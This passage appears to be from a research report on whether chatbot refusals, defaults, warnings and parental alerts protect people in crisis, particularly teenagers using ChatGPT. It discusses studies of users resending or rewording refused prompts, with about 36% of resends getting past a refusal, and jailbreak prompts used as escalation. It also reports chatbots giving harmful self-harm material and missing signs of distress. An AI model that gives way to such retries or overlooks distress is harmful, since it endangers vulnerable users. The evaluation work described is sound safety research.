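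Chatbots have differed widely in how they use this ability. *The Goldilocks Zone* put 30 questions about suicide to each of five AI tools, all of which companies have since replaced with newer versions. GPT-4 replied supportively to all 30 questions but never gave a crisis number. Google's Gemini gave a number in 29 replies but supportive content in only six. Eight of the 150 replies contained harmful material, all of them from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and the material was mostly in the web links that accompanied its answers.

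## Why people keep defaults and give up at small obstacles

Many people give up at everyday obstacles that are as easy to pass as a chatbot's refusal. The clearest evidence concerns defaults, the options that apply if a person does nothing. People tend to keep them even when changing is easy, which is called the default effect.

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed its retirement savings plan in 1998. Before the change, employees had to sign up. Afterward, the company enrolled new employees automatically and let them opt out. Of those hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it.

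Many of the new employees also kept the company's default contribution of 3% of pay and its default fund, a combination that few people had chosen before. Some of them would probably have saved more if they had chosen for themselves. A default can therefore keep people on a weak setting as well as a strong one, which matters when a company decides how protective a chatbot should be by default.

### Whether the causes apply to someone in distress

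Researchers usually propose three causes of default effects. One is effort, since changing an option takes time and thought, and people put it off. Another is implied endorsement, where people treat the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The default may also act as a reference point. People compare the alternatives with it, and giving up something they already have feels worse than never having had it.

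The effort of switching can't fully explain why people keep defaults. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, while 82% of those who had to opt out remained donors. Changing the answer took one click in either case.

Effort may deter a person in distress more than usual, because depression often drains energy and concentration. Someone who can barely answer messages is unlikely to search a menu for a way to switch off a protective setting. But retyping a question takes much less effort, and a person who is agitated rather than exhausted may have energy to spare.

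The effect of implied endorsement depends on whether users trust the chatbot. An adult who considers it knowledgeable might take a refusal as a sign that the request is dangerous, while a 15-year-old might see the refusal as another restriction imposed by adults. Endorsement can also mislead parents, who may assume that they don't need to supervise their child's use of a product labeled as suitable for teenagers.

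The reference point that a default sets seems least likely to help once someone has asked for something harmful. A parent who already receives safety alerts may feel that switching them off means giving up protection, but someone who is refused an answer they want has no such reason to accept the refusal.

Default effects are better evidence that protective settings work than that refusals do, because a setting applies before the user has decided anything, while a user who is refused has already decided to ask.

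### How large the effects are

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups in units of how much individuals vary. If half of people would choose an option when they have to opt in, an effect of this size means about 77% would have it when it is the default.

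The effects of defaults varied widely between studies. They were larger when the default seemed to work through endorsement or as a reference point. The analysis did not show the same pattern for effort, which is a difficulty for the friction argument because effort is the cause that most resembles friction.

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 results in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022) and found an average effect size of 0.43. They saw signs of moderate publication bias but concluded that nudges work. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high. A dispute about this bias makes the 0.43 average harder to trust.

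Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022). They combined several statistical models of how unfavorable results might have gone missing, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43.

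| Estimate | Average effect (d) | Share with the option, if 50% would otherwise have it |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 77% |
| All nudges, Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 | 69% |
| Nudges that include defaults, Maier and colleagues | 0.12 | 55% |
| All nudges, Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | 52% |

Some nudges could work well even if the corrected average is near zero, because Maier and colleagues found that the true effects probably differ between studies. Publication bias also can't explain the rise of 37 percentage points in participation in the retirement plan, which comes from a company's own records. But the correction is a good reason not to assume that a new nudge will work just because nudges work on average.

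For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained all the trials, published or not, run by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Few of the nudge units' trials used defaults, so the comparison is better evidence about reminders and redesigned letters, which are closer to most of the messages a chatbot shows.

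Even strong default effects can fade. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues followed nine American retirement plans and estimated that automatic enrollment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. People change jobs, and many withdraw the money when they leave. Early studies measured enrollment, before these losses could be seen.

The fading of a default's effect is less of a problem for a crisis that lasts an hour than for savings that have to last decades, because a protective setting only has to be on when the crisis comes. But a teenager may use a chatbot for years before then, with many chances to change the setting for some unrelated reason.

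### Interruptions that people can ignore

A Twitter experiment comes closer to a chatbot's warning, because it interrupted people who had already decided to post. When software flagged a post as likely to be offensive, Twitter showed some users a prompt to reconsider it. They could still send the post unchanged. Matthew Katsaros and colleagues reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022) that after seeing the prompt, people sent 69% of the posts unchanged, revised 22% and canceled 9%.

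Those figures make the prompt look more effective than it was, because some revised posts were still offensive and people sometimes reconsider without a prompt. The researchers randomly assigned some users to see no prompt, and users who saw prompts published 6% fewer offensive posts than that group. That reduction is worth having on a platform of that size, but it is much smaller than the 31% of posts that people changed or canceled.

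Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested stronger warnings in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022). They built a website that appeared to offer such material and randomly assigned 419 visitors to see one of several warnings or none. Nearly three quarters of visitors who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with about half of those who read that the material might be illegal or that police could trace them. Warnings about harm seemed to have less effect.

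In a second experiment, reported in *Warning Messages to Prevent Illegal Sharing of Sexual Images* (2022), Prichard and colleagues offered visitors free pornography in return for uploading sexual images of women. About 60% of those who saw no warning went ahead, compared with about 40% of those who saw one.

These effects are large for a few sentences on a screen, even though the people in both experiments were already trying to get something. However, the researchers could not see whether visitors who left went to another site. The most effective warnings also relied on fear of the police. A chatbot has no comparable threat to make to a person in distress, and trying to frighten that person could stop them from seeking help.

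### Two experiments with chatbots

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to complete short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot and with six versions that added friction. One version rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, and another made users draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. A third hid the reply unless the user held down four keys, and a fourth hid it unless the user kept resetting a 15-second timer. The fifth limited the chatbot to one sentence at a time, and the sixth had it respond only with questions.

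All six versions with friction raised workload. The task took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the slowest version. On average, every version with friction also took longer than writing without a chatbot, which removed the time saving that draws many people to chatbots. Everyone still finished the study, but this is weak evidence that people persist in general, because the participants had agreed to complete the tasks and received a $30 gift card.

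When the chatbot gave only one sentence at a time, users adapted by splitting their requests into smaller ones, sending about six messages per task instead of two. At least two people padded their prompts to meet the minimum length without adding any thought. One person gave up on the chatbot's hidden text and wrote the answer alone, which is the kind of response a safeguard depends on.

People also reacted differently to the same obstacle. Some found the chatbot's questions useful because answering them meant working out what they thought. One participant, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting facts, found them frustrating. Chen and Gero had rejected long waits at the design stage because they might feel like a punishment. A relevant question might also help someone who has just told a chatbot about a crisis more than a delay would, but a study of essay writing can't show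 that.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that don't block anything. A browser extension sends each exchange to a second AI model, usually from a different company than the chatbot's. If the second model detects one of 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery, overconfidence or encouragement of self-harm, a small label appears under the reply. The user can click it for an explanation or ignore it.

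Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found that awareness did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behavior. One participant did report putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot used flattery. A modest change could easily have gone unnoticed in such a small, short trial.

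The result fits the study of helpline boxes in search results, which also left the original material in place. Neither chatbot experiment included people in crisis, who might ignore a label more readily or take it more seriously.

### Which protections teenagers get without asking

ChatGPT for Teens applies some settings automatically, but somebody has to turn on the others. The table draws on *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media.

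| Protection | What turns it on | Whether a teenager can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced sensitive content | A stated or estimated age under 18 | Can't switch it off |
| Break reminders | The same | Can ignore them |
| Study Hours, when new chats begin in a tutoring mode | A teenager or linked parent | Can leave the mode within a chat |
| Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down | A teenager or linked parent | Can get around a parent's schedule through a device setting |
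| Alerts to a parent | Linking a parent's account to the teenager's | Can unlink the accounts |

A default setting that a teenager can't switch off doesn't depend on inertia to stay on. Parental alerts have to be set up by the family, so inertia leaves some teenagers without that protection.

Figures from social media suggest how large the difference could be. The Washington Post reported in *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them* (2024) that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's. That was roughly 2% of the app's teenage users in the United States, who then numbered about 20 million.

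Instagram later made restrictions automatic for teenagers. In April 2025, its owner, Meta, said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept them. Inertia doesn't explain all of that, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. The figure also leaves out children who registered as adults. Even so, the gap between under 10% and 97% is so wide that the default still looks important.

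No comparable figure for ChatGPT seems to be public. When the teen version came out in August 2026, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many accounts were linked. They added that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. Parents who have never raised the subject seem unlikely to have set up alerts.

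If 10% of teenagers had accounts linked to a parent's, even an alert system that never failed would reach only those teenagers' parents. Those parents would probably be the more attentive ones, so the teenagers with the least support at home might benefit least. Automatic alerts would reach more families, but a company would need a way to contact the parents, and an alert could endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive.

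### Whether the default reaches the right accounts

An automatic setting protects teenagers only if the software identifies them as teenagers. The Institute's testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then posed as young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

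The test doesn't show how often the system misses real teenagers. It covered only a few accounts for a week, and the system also uses patterns that adult testers may not imitate well, such as how long an account has existed and when its owner uses it. Still, a clear statement of age should be among the easiest signals to use.

A teenager who gave a false birth date isn't necessarily trying to evade a chatbot's safeguards. They might have entered it at age 11 to open an account for homework and forgotten about it by the time they are in crisis.

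### What the teen version changed

The Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026 and repeated the prompts after the launch. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Share of replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
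| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

On prompts about suicide and self-harm alone, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, while the share that gave any resource stayed at 88%. Clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT also refused every clear request for romantic or sexual roleplay, but it sometimes played a partner when the request was less obvious.

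The teen version may not have caused these changes. OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds, and the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that its design can't separate the two explanations. The results do show that a new protective default doesn't guarantee more protective replies.

Before the launch, nearly every reply to the prompts that called for a crisis resource contained a question, often about whether the user was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. A question adds gentle friction because it gives the user something to respond to other than the original request, and the chatbot can learn more about the danger from the answer. Removing these questions may have made the replies easier to read, but it also removed an interruption that could have been useful.

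Some reminders, such as those in the homework features, barely obstruct users. When testers asked for a completed assignment with the tutoring mode off, a reminder suggesting that mode appeared in 91% of attempts. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 attempts, up from about 80% before the launch. Because the testers wanted the answers, the test can't show how many real students would accept the tutoring, but it does show that a student can ignore the reminder and still get the completed assignment.

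### Break reminders and the first report on teen use

OpenAI released its first report on teen use on October 7, 2026. According to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day using ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. We can learn little from the average about the users most likely to be at risk. Among a million teenagers, just under 2% would still be nearly 20,000 people.

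OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The company presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but it gave no comparison group of teenagers who saw no reminder. In Prichard's first experiment, about a quarter of the visitors who saw no warning left anyway. Some teenagers would also have stopped without a reminder, because they had finished their homework or it was time for dinner. To measure the effect, OpenAI could withhold the reminder from a random share of long conversations and compare how soon conversations end with and without it.

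Most teenagers may never see a reminder. The Institute's testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of one conversation rather than total time on ChatGPT, so a teenager who often starts new chats could avoid them without meaning to.

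### Why parental alerts failed to arrive

To test the alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four fictional teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The danger was explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

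Alerts did arrive on two other accounts that testers had used for weeks. On one, before the launch, alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. On the other, after the launch, two alerts came within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. Later conversations about the same dangers produced no more alerts.

The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a single one is. If so, they would miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and mentions suicidal thoughts for the first time.

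OpenAI disputes the test. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and a spokesperson said most of the testing might have finished before then. The Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no timely alerts. Fowler (2026) makes the same point in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, but Fowler belongs to the Institute, so this is not independent confirmation.

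The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* doesn't report how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and those are the accounts that matter. The new accounts also differed from the older ones in more than their history. For example, the new accounts were free, while the account that produced alerts after the launch was paid. The test is good evidence that alerts can fail after an explicit disclosure, but it can't establish why. The Institute discloses that its funders include companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

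OpenAI says in its defense that alerts might not work for about three hours after a parent links accounts. That delay is itself a problem, because parents may link accounts when something has just frightened them. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help pages only after the Institute raised it, so until then parents had little reason to suspect it. By contrast, the Institute reports that when its testers disclosed similar dangers to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes.

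## What users do after a chatbot refuses

Whether a refusal protects someone depends on what they do next. They might leave, or accept something the chatbot offers instead, such as a helpline number or a conversation about how they feel. They might also repeat the request, reword it, explain why they are asking, start a new conversation or open a different chatbot.

In the mathematical model, resending, rewording, explaining and starting again all count toward the retry rate, while moving to another chatbot counts as substitution. Researchers mostly have to rely on logs to measure either one, and the kind of log determines what they can see.

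| What the user does next | Log of one conversation | Log of everything the person does on that service |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Silence | Silence, with no similar request later |
| Accepts an alternative | Visible only if they reply or click a link | The same |
| Resends the request | Visible | Visible |
| Rewords or explains it | Visible, but somebody has to judge what the message means | The same |
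| Starts a new conversation | Looks like leaving | Visible |
| Goes to another chatbot | Looks like leaving | Looks like leaving |

Silence is the hardest outcome to interpret, because the chat log looks the same whether the user called a helpline, opened a rival chatbot or fell asleep. Studies of more ordinary subjects have the same problem. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people discussed a purchase with a chatbot. In 49 of them, the user never returned to the subject, so nobody can tell whether they bought anything.

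A log can also record people as giving up when they didn't. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes a design assistant whose session logs counted some people as having abandoned work that they had exported after leaving the chat. Rewording is also hard to interpret. The assistant's chat users reworded their requests more often than people searching its gallery (44.4% against 33.1%), mostly because they wanted to change something the assistant had already made.

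### Story writers who resend a prompt

The most detailed public evidence on retries comes from people writing fiction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, which supplied two of the values in the mathematical model, studied 275,635 English prompts that asked ChatGPT for a story. Advait Deshmukh and colleagues took the prompts from WildChat, a collection of 4.8 million conversations with users who received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their logs.

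To find retries, the researchers grouped prompts that opened with much the same wording and linked each one to the most similar earlier version. This produced trees, each with a first prompt at the root and later versions branching from it. Of the 24,291 trees with at least two prompts, half contain three prompts or fewer, and the largest contains 1,811.

For 94.2% of the prompts that had an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation, so a study that looked at one conversation at a time would have missed it.

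ChatGPT refused about 23% of the sexually explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% were near-identical resends within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed any other reply. The 8% serves as a baseline because people also resend prompts that worked, to get another version of the story. The researchers compared each user with themselves, so the gap isn't merely due to habitual resenders getting more refusals. For the average user, about 36% of the resends got past the refusal.

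The 17% could be lower than the full retry rate because it excludes requests that people reworded or sent more than two hours later, or higher because it excludes people who gave up.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 people, of whom 40 give up and 60 send one more prompt each. About 10 of those 60 prompts would be resends. The retry rate among all 100 people would be 10% if the other 50 who sent a prompt had moved on to something else, but 40% if 30 of those 50 had reworded the same request. The published figure would be 17% in both cases.

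The story writers are also unusual. Of the story prompts, 43.5% were explicit, compared with 8.5% of the WildChat prompts from which the researchers drew them. Deshmukh and colleagues note that WildChat may have attracted people who were more technical than most, or who wanted to stay anonymous while sending prompts that other services disallow. Someone who wants the next chapter of an erotic story also has little to lose by trying all evening. A person in crisis might give up at once out of shame, or might press much harder because the matter feels urgent, so it isn't clear whether the story writers' behavior overstates or understates how persistent a person in crisis would be.

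People who send many versions of a prompt aren't always trying to get past a safeguard. Much of this persistence comes from interest in the subject. Among people who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, the trees of prompt versions were 1.78 times as large for explicit stories, and still 1.54 times as large when the researchers looked only at trees without refusals.

The study also looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to ignore its rules. Of the first jailbreak prompts in these trees, 83.1% were at the root, so most people who used one seem to have arrived with it rather than turned to it after a refusal. This supports the distinction between people who set out to defeat a safeguard and people who run into one.

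The 83.1% may be too high, though. The method identifies a new version of a prompt by its opening words. If a user rewrote the opening in response to a refusal, the method could treat the new prompt as the start of a separate tree and count the rewrite as planned in advance.

### How many people write again at all

Kireyev's study of refusals, which compared near-identical prompts that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused, also covers rewording. It uses data from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from a site for trying out models. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), people used LMSYS mainly to evaluate models, whereas WildChat is closer to everyday needs.

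Kireyev checked whether users wrote again in the same conversation after a first prompt that moderation software had scored as at least slightly risky. A language model then sorted the messages that contained text.

| The user's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Escalates, for example with a jailbreak or a threat | 19.5% | 6.5% |
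| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Anything else | 4.3% | 1.9% |

People who get an answer often ask for changes to it, which makes the 82.8% less surprising. The clearest signs of a refusal are that users escalate and complain more.

Kireyev's counts for the 13 samples large enough to analyze add up to about 22,200 conversations that began with a refusal. Users sent another message in only about 3,050 of them, or 14%. In the column for refusals, 78% of the users who wrote something were still after what the model had refused, which taken alone counts against the friction argument. But visible retries and escalations followed only about 9% of all refusals, or 11% if every blank message was also an attempt to retry. Escalation alone followed just over 2%.

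That 9% is a minimum for these users, because a retry in a new conversation looks like leaving. The story writers' figure of 94.2% can't be used to correct it. If only 5.8% of retries took place in the original conversation, 9 visible retries per 100 refusals would imply more than 150 retries in total, which is impossible if each refusal leads to at most one. The 94.2% covers only people who sent a whole prompt again, which they would mostly do in a new conversation, and leaves out short follow-ups within the old one.

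The true retry rate for these users could therefore be not much above 9%, or several times as high. In the mathematical model's main example, about 13% of users would get the harmful response if the retry rate were 9%, and about 34% would if it were 50%.

Kireyev also estimated how many users stopped writing because of the refusal. Refusals lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the 13 samples and had no clear effect in the other six. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the paper's figures imply that about 14% of users wrote again after a refusal, and that about 28% would have done so if the model had answered. So more than 70% would have stopped even if they had received an answer.

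Many people ask a chatbot one thing and leave, so most users who stop writing after a refusal are not reacting to it. Whether the refusal protects them depends less on why they leave than on whether they leave without the harmful answer and don't look for it elsewhere. These logs show that users left, but not whether they looked elsewhere.

With the same version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the share of users who wrote again by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, companies would face a tradeoff, because short refusals may end more attempts but may also end more conversations in which the chatbot could have helped.

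One sample seemed to show the opposite. After GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, users were 8.2 percentage points more likely to write again, although the interval runs from 5.9 points less likely to 22.2 points more likely. Kireyev traced the increase to a group of users who repeatedly sent the same prompts. When the comparison used only pairs of conversations from different people, the increase shrank to 1.9 points and could easily have been chance.

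Kireyev warns that both collections overrepresent enthusiasts and testers and that the results shouldn't be applied to consumer products. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and people may have learned since then what to expect from a refusal. Neither collection identifies users in crisis.

### How much people dislike refusals

Users who are dissatisfied with a refusal might try again or go elsewhere. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals because the model lacked some ability or information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against an ordinary reply, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time.

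A reply that raised an ethical concern and then answered anyway won 38% of the time, slightly more often than an ordinary reply. Some of those wins came against models that refused outright, and against ordinary replies it won 27% of the time. Voters still liked a warning followed by the answer far more than a refusal. But a warning protects nobody if a harmful answer follows it, so a company that trained its chatbot mainly to please voters would tend to weaken refusals as a safeguard.

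Voters preferred ethical refusals in 11% of comparisons when moderation software had flagged the prompt as unsafe, and in 7% when it had not. These refusals also did better when they were longer and closer to what the user had asked. Pasch's breakdown by subject includes hate, violence and illegal activity but not self-harm.

These votes are weak evidence of whether users ask again after a refusal. Voters saw the two replies side by side, so those who disliked a refusal often had an answer next to it and no reason to ask again. People can also resent a safeguard that protects them, as many drivers once resented seat belts.

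Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested different ways of refusing in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 American adults a harmless or harmful motive for asking a question, showed them a chatbot's reply and asked for ratings, collecting 3,840 in all. Participants liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive, and flat refusals least. Partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information without usable detail and doesn't say it is withholding anything, was the best-liked alternative to a full answer. It provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal, and people were more willing to use the chatbot again.

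Partial compliance could reduce retries, though the study didn't examine this, because users who don't notice that a chatbot has withheld something have less reason to ask again. It might instead increase them, much as unblurred images kept children on some pornography sites longer. Another risk is that the general information turns out to be useful after all, as Anthropic found in some of Claude's replies.

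The participants were playing a role and could not respond to the chatbot's reply, which ended each exchange. How they would have acted on a real need is unknown. The nine language models Zheng and colleagues tested used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal.

Explaining a refusal may help, but perhaps only the first few times. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a chatbot's replies to 18 factual questions. Some were correct, some were wrong, and in most groups some were refusals. The refusals had nothing to do with safety. When the chatbot gave a reason, it said it had found too little information or conflicting information.

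When two of the 18 replies were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. If this also happens with safety refusals, a chatbot that explains each refusal to someone who keeps asking would soon lose most of the gain in satisfaction.

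Participants also preferred a wrong answer to a refusal, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. Although little was at stake for them, the result suggests that having some answer is satisfying in itself, which would give people a reason to look for one elsewhere.

None of these studies measured whether a refusal hurt someone who was already distressed, which is a different matter from dissatisfaction.

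### Moving to another chatbot

Many people already have a second chatbot available. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which chatbots they had used in the past six months, 82.4% had used at least two and 52.9% at least three. Content filtering was one of their most common complaints, and content policy was a notable attraction of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

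The true share among ordinary users is probably lower, because Awan and colleagues recruited largely through Reddit technology forums and professional networks, and about four in five respondents used a chatbot daily. A 14-year-old with one chatbot app on a phone differs from these respondents, although opening another chatbot in a browser takes little more effort than a web search.

People who use several chatbots also may not switch between them after a refusal. Someone might write code with one and plan holidays with another, and never think of taking a refused question from the first to the second. The survey gives a rough idea of how many people could switch easily, but it doesn't measure how many actually switch after a refusal.

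Some people have reasons to stay with one model. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, one participant avoided leaving Gemini when discussing a hobby because it already had information about their interests, and explaining them to another model would take too much effort. The study also quotes a participant who, instead of switching, keeps pressing the same model until its answer is good enough.

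A person who has confided in one chatbot for months may be even more reluctant to go elsewhere. This would reduce substitution but might raise the retry rate, since the person has only one place to ask. A company that adds memory to its chatbot may therefore move the two rates in opposite directions.

How much switching matters also depends on what the other chatbots do. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They used a discrete-choice model, which infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of an option. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more than open-source models did. These refusals allowed weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky prompts.

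Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that proprietary models could gain market share if every model had to refuse the same requests. So when one company is stricter, some demand moves to its more lenient rivals. For someone in crisis, the protection from one chatbot's refusal would then depend partly on safeguards that the chatbot's maker doesn't control. Kireyev and Vitorino based the estimate on votes between pairs of replies, however, and did not follow users from one service to another.

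### What nobody has measured about people in crisis

No public data show what people in crisis do after a chatbot refuses them. The public logs come from story writers, enthusiasts and testers, and the experiments used paid or volunteer participants, some in assigned roles. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) is closer in subject, but its users followed a script, so it can't show how real people respond.

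Companies could find out much of what users do after a refusal. OpenAI already estimates how many people each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it has software that recognizes many of these conversations. It could also track activity across all of an account's conversations for an hour, a day and a week after a refusal.

To settle the question for its own chatbot, a company would have to publish how many people the chatbot refused when they asked for something that could help them hurt themselves. It would also have to report how many of them asked again in any form, how many attempts they made and how many eventually got the harmful answer. It would need separate figures for minors, for adults and for people who show signs of higher risk. An average across everyone would hide persistent users like those in the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample.

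Software alone couldn't reliably count how often users retry after a refusal. If a classifier misses a reworded request, the chatbot may answer it, and the retry won't be counted. The published retry rate would then be too low because it would leave out cases where the safeguard failed. Clinicians would have to read a random sample of what people wrote after a refusal, including messages the software had labeled harmless.

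A company could randomly vary the form of its refusals, though it could not ethically give harmful answers to a random group of people in crisis for comparison. Some users might get a short refusal with a helpline number, and others one that also asks whether they are safe right now. Comparing the two groups would show which version leads to fewer retries and which leads more people to accept help. Researchers could also use Kireyev's method to make an estimate from existing logs, without deliberately exposing users to harm.

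A company's own logs would still miss people who went to another chatbot or a search engine. Researchers could follow people across services with software like that used in Ofcom's study of children and pornography, which recorded visits to many sites with the participants' agreement. They could also ask people once the crisis is over. If one in a thousand of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate agreed to a follow-up, researchers would have 1,200 people from a single week, although those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

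Even complete records of what people asked and read would not show whether they were harmed. To find out, researchers would need permission to link chatbot records to hospital and death records. Because suicide is rare, they would also need data on a very large number of people to detect a difference in suicide rates.

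## When the safeguard fails a user who is not trying to evade it

The retry rates in the previous section measure what users do after a refusal, but some users who don't try to evade a safeguard are never refused, because the chatbot doesn't notice that they are in danger. For others, a safeguard works at first but fails later in the conversation. A chatbot may also decline to answer but tell the user how to get the answer.

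Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults from late 2025, in which 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those users, 11%, or about 80 people, said they had received harmful information about suicide, though 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. It seems unlikely that everyone who reported receiving harmful information was trying to evade a safeguard, though some may have been.

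### Distress that a chatbot doesn't recognize

People often don't say directly what is wrong. In a study of 35 visits to British family doctors, only four patients raised everything they wanted to discuss. Likewise, a student who asks a chatbot for help with coursework may mention in passing that they aren't sleeping, eating or going to class, without asking for help with any of it.

Peart and colleagues tested whether chatbots respond as well to information scattered across several messages as to the same information in one. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. Each scenario contains five signs of distress. In the mildest depression scenario, for example, the user apologizes for replying slowly and mentions sleeping badly.

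The simulated user works through everyday tasks, such as making dinner or answering a friend's message. In one version, all five signs appear together in the 21st message. In the other, they appear one at a time, five messages apart, ending in the 21st. A language model graded the chatbot's reply to that message on five levels, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had independently decided how strong the reply should be in each case. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the weaker requirement.

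The table shows the results from more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

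All six models did worse when the signs were spread out. Conversation length can't explain this, because both versions were equally long. The support workers also saw almost no reason for a weaker reply. Only one of them lowered their expectations, and only for one scenario.

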